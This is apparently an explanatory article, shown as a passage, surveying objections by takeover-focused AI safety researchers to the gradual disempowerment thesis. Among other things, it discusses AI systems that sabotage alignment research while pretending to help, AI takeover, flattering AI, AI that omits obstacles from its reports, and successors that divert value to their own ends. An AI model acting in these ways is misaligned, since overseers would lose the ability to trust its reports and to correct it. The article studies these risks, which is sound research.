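# Objections from takeover-focused AI safety researchers to prioritizing gradual disempowerment

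## What is gradual disempowerment, and who objects to making it a priority?

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in them, without a coordinated seizure of power by AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued in a paper released on 30 January 2025 that this is a risk. The same year, they published a version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They call the risk existential because they think the process could end in human extinction or in a loss from which humanity never recovers.

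Several researchers who work mainly on other AI dangers disagreed. Some study AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humans by deception or force. Others study how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Researchers in both groups doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger, or that it deserves effort that could go to preventing takeover and power grabs, though few of them call it impossible.

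### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues begin with today's economies, states and cultures, which they call societal systems, large arrangements that people influence and that shape people's lives in return. They describe these systems as "fairly aligned" with human interests, meaning that the systems broadly reward and produce what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the argument but finds this description generous. He thinks existing systems often serve people badly, and that people live tolerably under them only because modern economies have so much surplus to waste.

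People keep these systems serving their interests partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need their labour and thinking. A government that lets its population starve soon loses its soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it.

As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in paid work, decision-making, art and even companionship, the systems that relied on people can run without them. People then lose much of the leverage behind their deliberate efforts to influence those systems. For example, a strike is no threat once machines do the job. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because firms, ministries and armies that wait for human approval move more slowly than rivals that don't, and so lose ground to those that hand over more to AI.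 Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI can also pursue the reward more effectively than human staff did.

A state funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, because sick or rebellious workers pay less tax. Suppose AI companies come to earn most of the national income, and the state taxes their profits instead. An epidemic among working-age adults would then barely affect the budget. If AI systems also staffed the ministries and the police, officials would no longer need the cooperation of the people they neglect. Elections may continue and a decent government may keep the hospitals open, but an indifferent government would no longer have these selfish reasons to do so.

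Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much here. He thinks ordinary people's power to rebel or withhold their work matters more, and even dictators have had to respect that power. Researchers can study the effect of taxation by looking at governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes on wages, but those governments still need human soldiers and officials, and there is no country where researchers can observe what happens when a state needs neither.

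Culture has faced a similar constraint, since beliefs that left their followers idle or dead tended to die out. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's critics, says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the paper makes a "great point" here, which is that competition has so far confined cultures to forms that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once human labour is obsolete, that constraint disappears, and a culture can drift far from what is good for its members without losing out to its neighbours.

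Kulveit and colleagues then describe how the three systems affect one another. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI can spend part of the profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes make further replacement easier, which brings in more profit. AI also gives states stronger means of shaping what citizens believe, and citizens find it harder to organize in response. People have often used one system to repair another, as when voters make the state correct a market, but this fails if they are losing influence over the state as well. By the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Keeping billions of humans alive and well takes substantial resources, so even their survival comes into doubt.

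The critics accept much of this. Davidson agrees that humans will stop earning wages. Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, in effect agrees too. Commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of proposed studies, he wrote that full automation would presumably arrive quickly whatever researchers did to make AI complement human workers. The critics dispute the inference from lost wages to lost influence. Someone who stops working may still own shares, hold office or have a vote, and the critics think these matter more than Kulveit and colleagues allow.

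### How it differs from a takeover

Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has addressed either deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, or AI takeover. In the usual takeover scenario, an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what the people it should serve want. It also seeks power, going after resources and control beyond what its task and its overseers allow. It may behave well at first to avoid correction, then act abruptly once it can win. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and researchers look for ways to keep models honest, largely because of concerns about misuse and takeover.

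The gradual scenario has no such villain. Mowshowitz writes that it doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, misunderstand or disobey their instructions, turn on people, or collude. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to the paper that he saw no reason to expect a critical mass of AI systems to collude against humans, given that American and Chinese systems would hardly cooperate with each other. Mowshowitz answered that the paper assumes no collusion. He thinks rivalry among AI systems makes matters worse, because it forces every owner to give them more autonomy. The claim that the scenario doesn't require misalignment is much more contentious, and most of the critics discussed here disagree with the authors about it.

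Kulveit and colleagues' claim about alignment concerns a narrow and common sense of the word, single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what one person or organization (its principal) wants. They consider this insufficient because it ensures that the system obeys but doesn't determine what competition will drive the principal to order. For example, a freight company might have a perfectly obedient AI. The directors ask for lower costs, and the system replaces the drivers and later the planners. A competitor then begins to win contracts by letting its own AI set prices by the minute, so the directors stop reviewing prices too. The system has followed every instruction, but people play a smaller and smaller part in running the company.

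Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. Humanity first has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then has to keep effective control of the future while AI outperforms people at essentially everything. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, likewise told Robert Wiblin in an interview on 21 August 2025 that people can lose control even if every AI does exactly as it is told.

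Total disempowerment would leave no human with meaningful control, while power concentration would leave a few humans in control and most without it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that humanity as a whole could lose its influence. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series often discussed alongside their paper, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that the vast majority of people could be disempowered as states and companies lose their reason to care about them. The essays focus on economic and political incentives, whereas the paper also covers slow cultural changes that need not benefit anyone. Some critics accept most of *The Intelligence Curse* but reject the idea of total disempowerment.

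### The objectors

The four researchers most prominent in the dispute disagree with one another about which danger should get the attention that might otherwise go to gradual disempowerment.

Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which is known for work on AI control, or getting useful and safe work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* he doubts that the loss of human labour would cause deaths on a huge scale or strip all humans of power, though he calls substantial concentration of power among a smaller group "quite plausible". His main worry is technical misalignment, which he thinks is "pretty likely" to disempower everyone, and he says this is why he works on it.

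Fabien Roger has worked with Greenblatt on AI control and approaches the question similarly. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agents, approaches it differently and has criticized control research as aimed at the wrong part of the problem. Even if all three agreed to set gradual disempowerment aside, they would still disagree about what to work on instead.

Davidson specializes in AI-enabled coups, in which a few people use AI to take over a state, so he readily accepts that most people could lose their power to AI even if every system obeys its owner. In notes on the paper that he labels "very rough", he asks for a version of its scenario that does not rely crucially on misalignment, leaves all humans without power, and is about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. He has not heard of one that meets all three conditions.

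That test sets a high bar, and one of the paper's authors said so in the comments, arguing that a risk need only be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed the complaint was fair and qualified his summary. A danger can fail his comparison and still be real, so the test is much more relevant to dividing effort among risks than to judging whether what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen.

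Davidson accepts that disempowerment could happen without coordinated power-seeking, and calls that possibility "kinda understudied". He finds the argument much more convincing when most people lose power and a few owners and officials keep it. He treats this as a different mechanism from a coup, because the elite need not set out to seize anything. He also tried to build the strongest case for total disempowerment with the alignment problem solved, and found a coherent scenario that persuaded him more than he had expected. He still guessed that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure is a hunch he formed after a couple of days with the paper. Even if it is right, total disempowerment would deserve some attention, provided those other dangers are as large as he believes.

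### The exchange

The first objections appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, on 30 January 2025, the day the paper came out. Greenblatt doubted that the scenario would happen if developers achieved single-single alignment at a low alignment tax (the extra cost or lost performance from using an aligned system instead of a less aligned one).

On 2 February Kulveit answered that replies of this kind tend to play "shell games". He meant that people defending one societal system often rely on another to solve the problem. Asked how people without wages would keep any economic power, a defender answers that the state will tax AI and share out the proceeds. The defender argues that the state will do so because voters insist, that voters will insist because a healthy culture keeps them informed, and that culture will stay healthy because people have money and pay for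 what is good for them. This last step assumes the economic power that the defender was supposed to explain. Each answer is reasonable if the other systems keep working, but the paper claims that they all weaken together.

The charge is fair against anyone who reasons in that circle, but not against an objector who relies on something outside the three systems, such as a trustworthy AI adviser for every citizen. Davidson later replied differently, asking why systems that reinforce one another and start out good would not keep one another good. Feedback between systems amplifies movement in either direction, so the loops alone cannot show that things get worse. There must also be an initial push the wrong way, and *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that it comes when the systems stop depending on human work. The shell-game point does not settle whether that push is strong enough to overcome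 property, law and the wish of powerful people to stay powerful.

The discussion turned to remedies on 31 May 2025, when Greenblatt published a post on mitigations. He wrote it in about an hour and a half, partly in response to the list of research projects. He said the measures were the best ones for people who hold this worry, and that he was not recommending them based on his own view of the risks. His main suggestions included AI representatives, systems that each advise one person and act in that person's interests. These would let people use what the field calls strategy-stealing, on the assumption that anyone with aligned AI can copy a rival's strategy and so keep their share of influence. Greenblatt also suspected that takeoff, AI's move from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be too fast for growing public awareness to help much. Kulveit replied on 4 June that individual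 AI representatives do not solve the problem. Davidson's notes followed later in 2025 and drew long replies from the paper's authors.

Between them, the objectors and others who share their doubts have raised these points:

- The scenario depends on misaligned AI, so it belongs to a problem that researchers already work on.
- If AI is aligned, a few people end up with power, and humanity as a whole does not lose it.
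- People who own capital and have loyal AI can keep their share of influence.
- Aligned AI would warn people of what was coming and help them to coordinate against it.
- The danger unfolds slowly enough for people to deal with it later, with much better AI to help them.
- If AI progress is very fast, the gradual phase may be too short to matter.
- An extra hour or dollar does more good against takeover or human power grabs.
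- A story in which nobody seizes power can give AI companies and governments an excuse.

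## Is gradual disempowerment just misalignment?

The first condition in Davidson's test, that the scenario shouldn't rely crucially on misalignment, matters most to people who already work on aligning AI. If humans can lose their influence only when AI systems are misaligned, gradual disempowerment looks like another reason to solve alignment. Davidson comes close to this conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he calls gradual disempowerment a "useful lens" on misalignment and power concentration but doubts that it is an important risk in its own right.

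Another commenter on the paper reached a similar view for a different reason. The commenter argued that companies and bureaucracies have long served people badly, and that AI would continue the trend. But the last step, at which humans drop out of decisions altogether, seemed to the commenter to require AI that doesn't share human goals or won't accept correction, which is a failure alignment researchers have always worried about.

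Kulveit began his reply to Davidson by saying that the debate would benefit from a better account of what people mean by "misalignment" and "solving alignment". Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, but a substantial part would remain even if everyone agreed on the definitions.

### What "aligned" can mean

The word "alignment" was ambiguous before this dispute. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, used it broadly. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, later defined it more narrowly, to cover only what an AI system is trying to do.

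People in the current debate apply at least four standards, each more demanding than the last. Suppose a newspaper's owner asks an AI system to increase readership.

- An AI that follows instructions uses any method the owner hasn't forbidden, including false headlines.
- An AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably, won't print falsehoods if the developer objects to lying. It may still fill the paper with whatever holds attention.
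- An AI that serves the owner's considered interests warns that the paper is becoming something the owner will be ashamed of, and looks for another way to keep it solvent.
- An AI that serves humanity's interests also gives weight to the readers, even when this costs the owner money.

Kulveit thinks convincing versions of gradual disempowerment can happen with AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and isn't egregiously bad at resolving conflicts. He accepts that the scenario depends on misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer), or if it simply means that somebody has solved AI safety.

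Davidson found this clarification useful but still disagreed. He said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI if AI resolved its developer's conflicting wishes as well as a fairly competent human would. Another commenter pointed out that AI this well behaved presumably wouldn't seek power either, which makes the comparison odd. Davidson accepted a rewording, that he would rank gradual disempowerment well below power-seeking overall if it were a danger only in worlds with such AI. He still had one reservation about AI that resolves the conflicts badly and hides the fact.

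He also wants aligned AI to do more than leave people alive. It should be truthful and represent the interests of the people it works for, so his standard is close to serving a user's considered interests. This explains why he sees misalignment in scenarios that the paper does not treat as misalignment. One co-author, replying to Davidson, imagined leaders who accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power in the short term to have any later.

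Davidson said this story involves misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represents the leader's interests. The author disagreed, arguing that reality can force trade-offs on people, who then often make selfish, short-sighted choices. An AI that openly offers the bargain and keeps to it has done what the leader asked, but it hasn't served the leader's considered interests if a loyal and equally competitive successor was available. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a loyal AI would put the leader at a disadvantage, as well as about what "misalignment" means.

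In the discussion under the paper, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes identified a related problem with an argument he associates with Christiano. The argument is roughly that if people end up unhappy with the future despite having had AI help and the chance to change course, their AI can't really have been aligned with them. Byrnes thinks this inference fails when preferences conflict. Someone may want to avoid a disaster but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI that respects the immediate wish is still following the person's preferences, even if this leads to the person's death.

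Developers could build AI that favours the preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes sees the appeal, but such a system would partly steer its user towards wisdom, and developers would have to want to build it. He argued both sides at length without settling on one. His point about inference is still a good reason not to treat every bad outcome as proof that some AI was misaligned. That would make the critics right by definition that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment, but it wouldn't explain what causes disempowerment.

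Krueger takes "alignment is solved" to mean that developers can easily make AI that tries to do what its principal intends. This is close to Kulveit's standard, that AI does what the developer wants and approves of. Krueger denies that solving alignment in this sense would prevent gradual disempowerment. He adds that even if it would, gradual disempowerment could still be an important problem, since nobody can assume that researchers will solve alignment.

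### Whose wishes count

An AI system can meet a high standard of loyalty to something other than a person. Kulveit says the paper assumes that institutions' AI will serve the institutions' interests, not the people nominally in charge. If the US government's AI is aligned to the state in general, he expects officials to end up rubber-stamping its decisions, with no human holding real power. If it is instead aligned to particular people, such as the president, the country moves from a republic towards personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

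Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people. These are fair challenges to the claim that all humans lose power, but "the state's goals" is still ambiguous. A developer has to choose whether it means the state's constitution, its current policies or whatever helps it outlast rival states.

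In the discussion under the paper, Greenblatt conceded that people would be in trouble if they literally aligned every AI to something like a non-profit's mission. He expects them to avoid this because they could ask AI that is loyal to individuals what the arrangement would lead to. One of the paper's authors asked whether he believed that current systems are aligned to individual humans at all. The author's impression was that they aren't, and that nobody seriously aims for it.

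Wentworth's proposed solution depends on this distinction. Mowshowitz had written that current technical plans are necessary but insufficient, and that nobody knows what to do even if they succeed. Wentworth answered that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. Researchers often call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Wentworth means something stronger, which he also distinguishes from Christiano's use of the term. In his sense, a corrigible AI works as an extension of its user, as a part serves a larger whole. He compares it to gaining prosthetic legs rather than having someone carry you around in a sedan chair.

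Among the four standards, this comes closest to serving a user's considered interests, but the AI makes the user more capable of pursuing those interests and doesn't decide what they are. People who became much more capable in this way would be less likely to fall behind the systems around them, so the idea addresses the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Greenblatt agreed with Wentworth but noted that Kulveit and colleagues don't. One of them confirmed this and said, though not with certainty, that even fully aligned personal AI might fail to solve collective action problems.

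Wentworth admits that corrigibility in his sense is still at the conceptual stage. Max Harms, interviewed by Wiblin, proposes training AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values or harmlessness goals. Developers would reward behaviour such as willingness to shut down or surrender power. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's notions of manipulation, empowerment and corrigibility rest on mistaken intuitions about free will, and may have no precise definitions to build on. Approximate corrigibility might still help, but Wentworth's claim would then be much weaker, because small departures from true corrigibility could add up over years of delegation.

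Wentworth's answer also depends on who the user is. A corrigible system owned by a newspaper company serves the company, including its habit of chasing attention. The answer works if individuals have these systems and enough power to act on what they learn. It doesn't by itself rule out institutions using equally corrigible AI to do without those individuals.

### Christiano's two failures

Davidson compares the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment to an older scenario from Christiano. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong without a malicious machine suddenly outwitting its creators.

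The slow way, which he called "going out with a whimper", could happen because machine learning is good at achieving goals people can measure. A city might train an AI to reduce reported crime because it can't easily measure safety, and the AI could succeed by discouraging people from reporting crimes. If society hands more and more decisions to systems that optimize such measures, it can drift far from what people care about while the figures improve.

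The sudden way, "going out with a bang", involves influence-seeking patterns of behaviour. Christiano thought training could produce them in AI, much as competitive economies and natural ecosystems do. These patterns could spread, come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause an abrupt breakdown.

Christiano's slow scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, though Davidson suggests the paper may assume somewhat better alignment than Christiano did. Greenblatt thinks the difference between the two stories is important, and he was somewhat sceptical of the paper's version even if developers fail to solve alignment. The causes also differ. In Christiano's story, people train AI on a poor substitute for what they want. Kulveit and colleagues add that the institutions giving the orders may stop pursuing what is good for people once they no longer need them. Better ways of measuring safety could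 save Christiano's city, but they wouldn't help if the city government no longer had a reason to keep its residents safe.

Kulveit and colleagues cited Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. Greenblatt objected that this is inaccurate because one of the two scenarios in Christiano's essay includes sudden disempowerment. As he reads the essay, Christiano was mostly arguing against a sudden jump in capability that surprises developers. AI could become powerful gradually, in full view, and people could still lose control of it abruptly. So the paper can't rely on Christiano to show that slow progress in AI leads to a slow loss of control, since his essay supports that possibility without ruling out a sudden loss.

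### Can AI stay slightly misaligned?

Davidson grants for the sake of argument that gradual disempowerment is a distinct risk when AI is somewhat misaligned. But he thinks that the danger from badly misaligned AI is an ordinary takeover, and that this scenario wouldn't happen if AI were very well aligned. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be a distinct risk only if AI stayed somewhat misaligned throughout the process, and he doubts that AI would stay that way.

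He imagines people setting millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment. Each AI thinks more than a hundred times as fast as a human, so it does over a century of thinking in a year, and the AIs keep working for years while human influence declines. He suggests that there may be two "basins of attraction", meaning conditions that a system tends to settle into.

In one scenario, the AI systems doing alignment research are aligned enough to make some progress. They produce better aligned successors, which do more useful alignment work, and the process repeats. In the other scenario, the systems are too misaligned to make much progress. They may be sabotaging the research while pretending to help, in which case the danger is the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

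Davidson also considers a less sinister reason for failure. The AI might care only about its immediate reward, with no motive to help with alignment but no plan to obstruct it either. Once it has the reward, it doesn't collude with other systems or keep covering its tracks. He thinks people would probably notice this and try to correct it. Their attempts might produce truly aligned AI or accidentally produce AI that seeks power on a global scale, and either result would end the middle condition between the two.

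He doesn't present this as proof. He says that partial misalignment might persist, and that people might solve the technical problem and then choose not to make AI truthful or align it to human interests. He thinks the gradual disempowerment framework is most useful in those cases.

The argument is strong against a scenario that takes several decades. If AI can do most other research, it would be strange if alignment research alone made no progress. But alignment research is useful only insofar as people can tell good results from bad ones. A commenter trying to describe Kulveit's outlook suggested that AI might seem perfectly aligned for as long as anyone could test it, but have flaws that appear only over longer periods. The same commenter thought commercial pressure might produce AI that excels at most work but remains poor at messy problems like alignment, which are hard to learn from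 training data. Another replied that even incremental progress on alignment could be fast enough to finish within months or years.

Developers also might not all end up in the same basin. A careful company could reach the good one while its rivals sell cheaper systems that haven't reached it. One of the paper's authors also suggested, in reply to Davidson, that people might knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand it power even when they could build something safer. In that case competition would have pushed them into the bad basin, and calling the result a takeover would leave out that cause.

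### Davidson's best case against himself

Davidson then constructed the strongest story he could in which partial misalignment persists. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs that each develop their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt it for particular markets. None of the AI systems seek power, but a person or company gains a large competitive advantage by using systems that aren't fully aligned.

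People's values then shift to justify what is profitable. They decide that AI may sometimes pursue its own preferences, even when they see no value in what it is doing. They support AI rights, or successionism, the belief that AI should inherit the future from humans. They say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Companies respond by selling flattering, subtly addictive products and doing less research on what people are losing.

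Some sensible people notice what is happening, invest their money, and reluctantly use the same misaligned AI to keep their share of influence, but their numbers shrink. Those who find this distasteful start fewer companies, and those who take part often change their beliefs to feel better about it. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that return less than 1% of the value to their owner and divert the rest to their own purposes. The leaders of companies and states fail to stop this partly because they aren't going to die. Humanity loses nearly everything it might have done with the rest of the universe, but its ideologies deny that this is a loss.

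This story also contains answers to the argument about two basins. Working out what people would want on reflection may be extremely hard, especially as AI takes on more complicated activities. The difficulty may grow with the AI's intelligence, so that even millions of tireless researchers don't catch up. Meanwhile, a shrinking share of the economy's effort goes to the problem.

Davidson judged the threat coherent and "interesting" but wasn't convinced it would happen. He doubted that culture would change so much, because radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and people in this future would live a very long time. He also expected power to be more concentrated, which would make it easier for leaders to coordinate. One of the paper's authors replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave work and drift away from the places where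 culture is made. The authors expect almost everyone to lose influence in the same way.

That answers the point about generations well, but the story's weakest assumption is that misaligned AI keeps a large competitive advantage for so long. If a loyal system performed equally well for the same price, the sensible minority could use it and stop giving up 99% of the value.

In his reply to Greenblatt, Krueger gave a reason why loyal AI might continue to cost more. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, he argued, its owner can't responsibly trust it without strong assurance, meaning good evidence that it is aligned. He expects high-quality assurance to be extremely costly. A company that pays for it will lose to one that releases its AI because it seems aligned. The trade-off between safety and performance therefore remains even after the technical problem of alignment is solved, because owners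 still have to find out whether their systems are aligned.

Krueger gave the example of an AI that does exactly what its principal intends. It truthfully reports that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, and that this successor would let the principal win. He thinks people will take this gamble. If they took it seven times in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be slightly below half, even though the first AI deceived no one.

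Krueger identifies a real gap in Davidson's argument. The self-improving cycle of alignment research helps only if people can recognize the better system and are willing to spend the resources to check. But Krueger doesn't show that checking will remain resource-intensive for decades. An AI that people had already verified might inspect its successors with little effort, and Greenblatt expects alignment to require something closer to a one-time investment than a continuing burden. Still, people would need that first verified AI before competition led most of them to stop waiting for checks.

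A careless check could miss a small flaw in an AI system. For example, a system working on alignment might often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. It could do this without wanting power or intending sabotage, but the people relying on its results would still be misinformed, and enough omissions could slow the research. Davidson expects people to correct the system if they notice the problem, but they may never notice if checking takes too much work.

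### Does the label change what anyone should do?

If "misalignment" includes every AI system that fails to serve people's considered interests, Davidson is largely right about his first condition, because the most persuasive stories of total disempowerment do involve such systems. One of the paper's authors conceded something similar when replying to him. The author's main worry was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would keep people from adopting a known solution to alignment. The author described this outcome as "misalignment despite also having a solution".

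But alignment researchers aren't necessarily set up to solve every problem that depends on misalignment. A team at an AI company can discover how to make a model truthful, but it can't persuade customers to prefer that model to a flattering one, make the company sell it, or choose whom a government's AI will serve. There is good reason to object when critics move from "this involves misaligned AI" to "people already work on this", because the first statement relies on a broad sense of "misaligned" and the second on a narrow one.

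The fact that a scenario relies on misalignment isn't reassuring either. One of the paper's authors told Davidson that this is a very weak condition, since current systems aren't aligned. Another commenter noted that human obsolescence makes misalignment more dangerous, because even fairly serious misalignment might stop short of catastrophe if the economy still needed people. Someone replied that terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and suggested that this was because the governments needed them. So an alignment researcher who regards gradual disempowerment as a branch of misalignment still has a reason to care how much institutions depend on people.

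The label does affect which remedies look promising. Greenblatt thinks most of the measures in the original paper would do little against misaligned AI that seeks power. Someone who expects that danger should favour technical work over measures such as taxes on AI revenue. Someone who expects Davidson's middle condition should also want alignment research, but with different tests. An evaluator looking for an attempted takeover checks whether a model sabotages its overseers or hides its intentions. An evaluator looking for the slower failure would also have to check whether people who rely on a model's advice for years end up better informed and more able to get what they want.

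## Does the scenario end with a few people in power rather than none?

Even if AI systems reliably do what their principals want, somebody has to be the principal. The critics think this person or small group would keep power while most people lost it, so they expect aligned AI to lead to power concentration or deliberate misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the underlying argument about aligned AI in general. It argues that a system powerful enough to dominate humanity would let whoever controlled it do the same, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

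In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a small group of humans. They ask readers to also consider that much of this power could pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans in general.

### Three routes to rule by a few

A coup is the most direct way for a few people to take power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could replace them and obey only the dictator. Plotters might also take over an automated army through political subversion, a cyberattack or instructions hidden in its software by insiders.

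A company or country could pull ahead without breaking any law. Under ordinary exponential growth, a firm that starts 10% larger than its rival stays 10% larger. But if growth speeds up as firms get bigger, a small lead widens even when everyone follows the same growth path. For example, if each firm's growth rate is proportional to its size, the larger firm's lead will have grown from 10% to about 83% by the time the smaller firm has grown fivefold.

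*The Intelligence Curse* describes how power might lawfully concentrate inside a company. AI replaces the junior staff first and then the managers. Finally, some boards decide that AI runs the business better than the chief executive. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, but even then the shareholders own the company.

Power can also become concentrated without anyone intending it. Elites might let markets, competition and cultural change run their course, while people without capital or high office lose influence as a side effect. Davidson concedes that this is a different mechanism from a coup, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he worries more about coups, which he expects to concentrate power more extremely.

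*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes prompted mostly by exchanges with Ammann, separates who ends up with power from whether anyone planned it. The speed of a power shift doesn't reliably show whether it was planned. Politicians could follow a ten-year scheme to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, whereas companies competing to release highly persuasive AI could accidentally disempower most people within months. The notes also raise the possibility that power ends up spread across many nonhuman actors, in which case humans could lose all power even if no single AI ruled.

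Duvenaud asks at what point growth becomes a power grab. An AI company might buy its competitors, campaign against a law it dislikes, and win a contract to run a government's tax office, and each step could be ordinary business. Investigators looking for a coup might check military software for hidden loyalties and find nothing wrong. So even if some humans always stay in power, research on coups doesn't cover everything that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

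### Is selfishness enough to keep some humans in control?

In the discussion under the paper, Roger asked how everyone could lose power. He argued that several features of today's world would have to change first. Societies don't give AI strong rights, such as the right to own property, so the owners of capital are human. Those owners know what their AI is doing to the world and can put it to another use if they dislike the results. The great powers also aren't fighting a war that could destroy humanity. Roger asked for one concrete story in which shareholders lose their purchasing power under these conditions.

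One commenter answered that knowing about a danger doesn't give people the will or the ability to resist strong incentives. AI companies continue despite knowing the risks, often arguing that a competitor would otherwise get there first. This is a good reason to doubt that well-informed owners will act wisely. But it isn't the story Roger asked for, because the reckless companies still belong to their shareholders.

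AI rights may better explain how the scenario could end with no people in power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, proposes AI-run corporations called A-corps and considers the objection that they would hasten gradual disempowerment. It replies that the returns from AI would otherwise probably go to the few companies that own the technology, and that humans could still vote and regulate AI. The second reply relies on the state to correct the economy, the kind of move Kulveit calls a shell game.

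Greenblatt argues that shareholders, directors and officials each have a selfish reason to reject any arrangement that would take away their power, so his argument doesn't depend on voters or on agreements between leaders. They can let AI make every decision and still keep that power, because what matters in the end is who gets to spend the profits. Corruption and conflict waste resources, but they usually move power from one human to another, and Greenblatt sees no reason for them to move it from humans to AI. He admits that selfish competition could in principle do so much collateral damage that every human ended up with almost nothing, but he hasn't seen a plausible case for it.

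Krueger replied with a simple model of two competing teams, each made up of humans and AI. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B ask for the same, but only if they stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive but that its humans will no longer be in power.

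Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and he changed the model. In his version, the humans in team B ask their AI to maximize the humans' expected power, and one team starts with a random lead of up to three months. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does and still let its humans decide how the resources are eventually used. B then wins almost half the time, even if the winner takes everything.

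If alignment isn't solved, B might pause for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. After pausing, B wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Its chance of winning with its humans in control is therefore one in six. Greenblatt regards the other five-sixths as a failure to align AI, made worse by a rival that didn't care about control, and doesn't think "gradual disempowerment" describes it well.

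Krueger and Greenblatt disagree about how much a team loses by keeping humans in charge. If humans have to understand and approve each decision, they will slow their team down, and Krueger's prediction is reasonable. If they only need a secure right to decide later how the proceeds are used, the team could lose very little. Greenblatt's argument is stronger when AI is loyal and the owners can verify that it is. But people who have stopped following what their company does may find it hard to tell whether they still have that right.

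People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that several parties can lose control at once, and cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A failure in those services could affect many companies without giving anyone else control. This makes a shared loss easier to imagine, but companies could recover from an ordinary failure, and Roger asked about a permanent loss.

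### Davidson's tenfold estimate

Davidson tried to write a story in which alignment is solved but nobody keeps power, and it comes closest to what Roger wanted. As in his story about partly misaligned AI, customers prefer flattery, but here developers know how to make AI truthful. They choose not to sell it, partly because truthful systems make them look bad. The companies won't admit this even internally, so their own executives and owners eventually lack honest advice too. Governments also prefer AI that flatters their motives. A few people still use loyal AI to hold on to their wealth, but this might be less than 1% of the total, and these people would lose the vote if humanity voted on how to use the resources of space.

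He gave reasons to doubt these steps himself. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its work, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves, and their companies could use such systems internally without selling them. He guessed that stories like this are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

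Davidson's ratio covers only part of gradual disempowerment. It leaves out total disempowerment through somewhat misaligned AI, which he considers the most distinctive version of the threat. It also counts market drift that leaves a few owners in control as power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment. Someone could accept his ratio and still think that the processes the paper describes are among the likelier ways for most people to lose their influence.

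### Who gives an institution its orders?

Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI, especially since so few people would need to cooperate. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker or as digital copies while their AI delegates competed, then take control of the delegates' resources.

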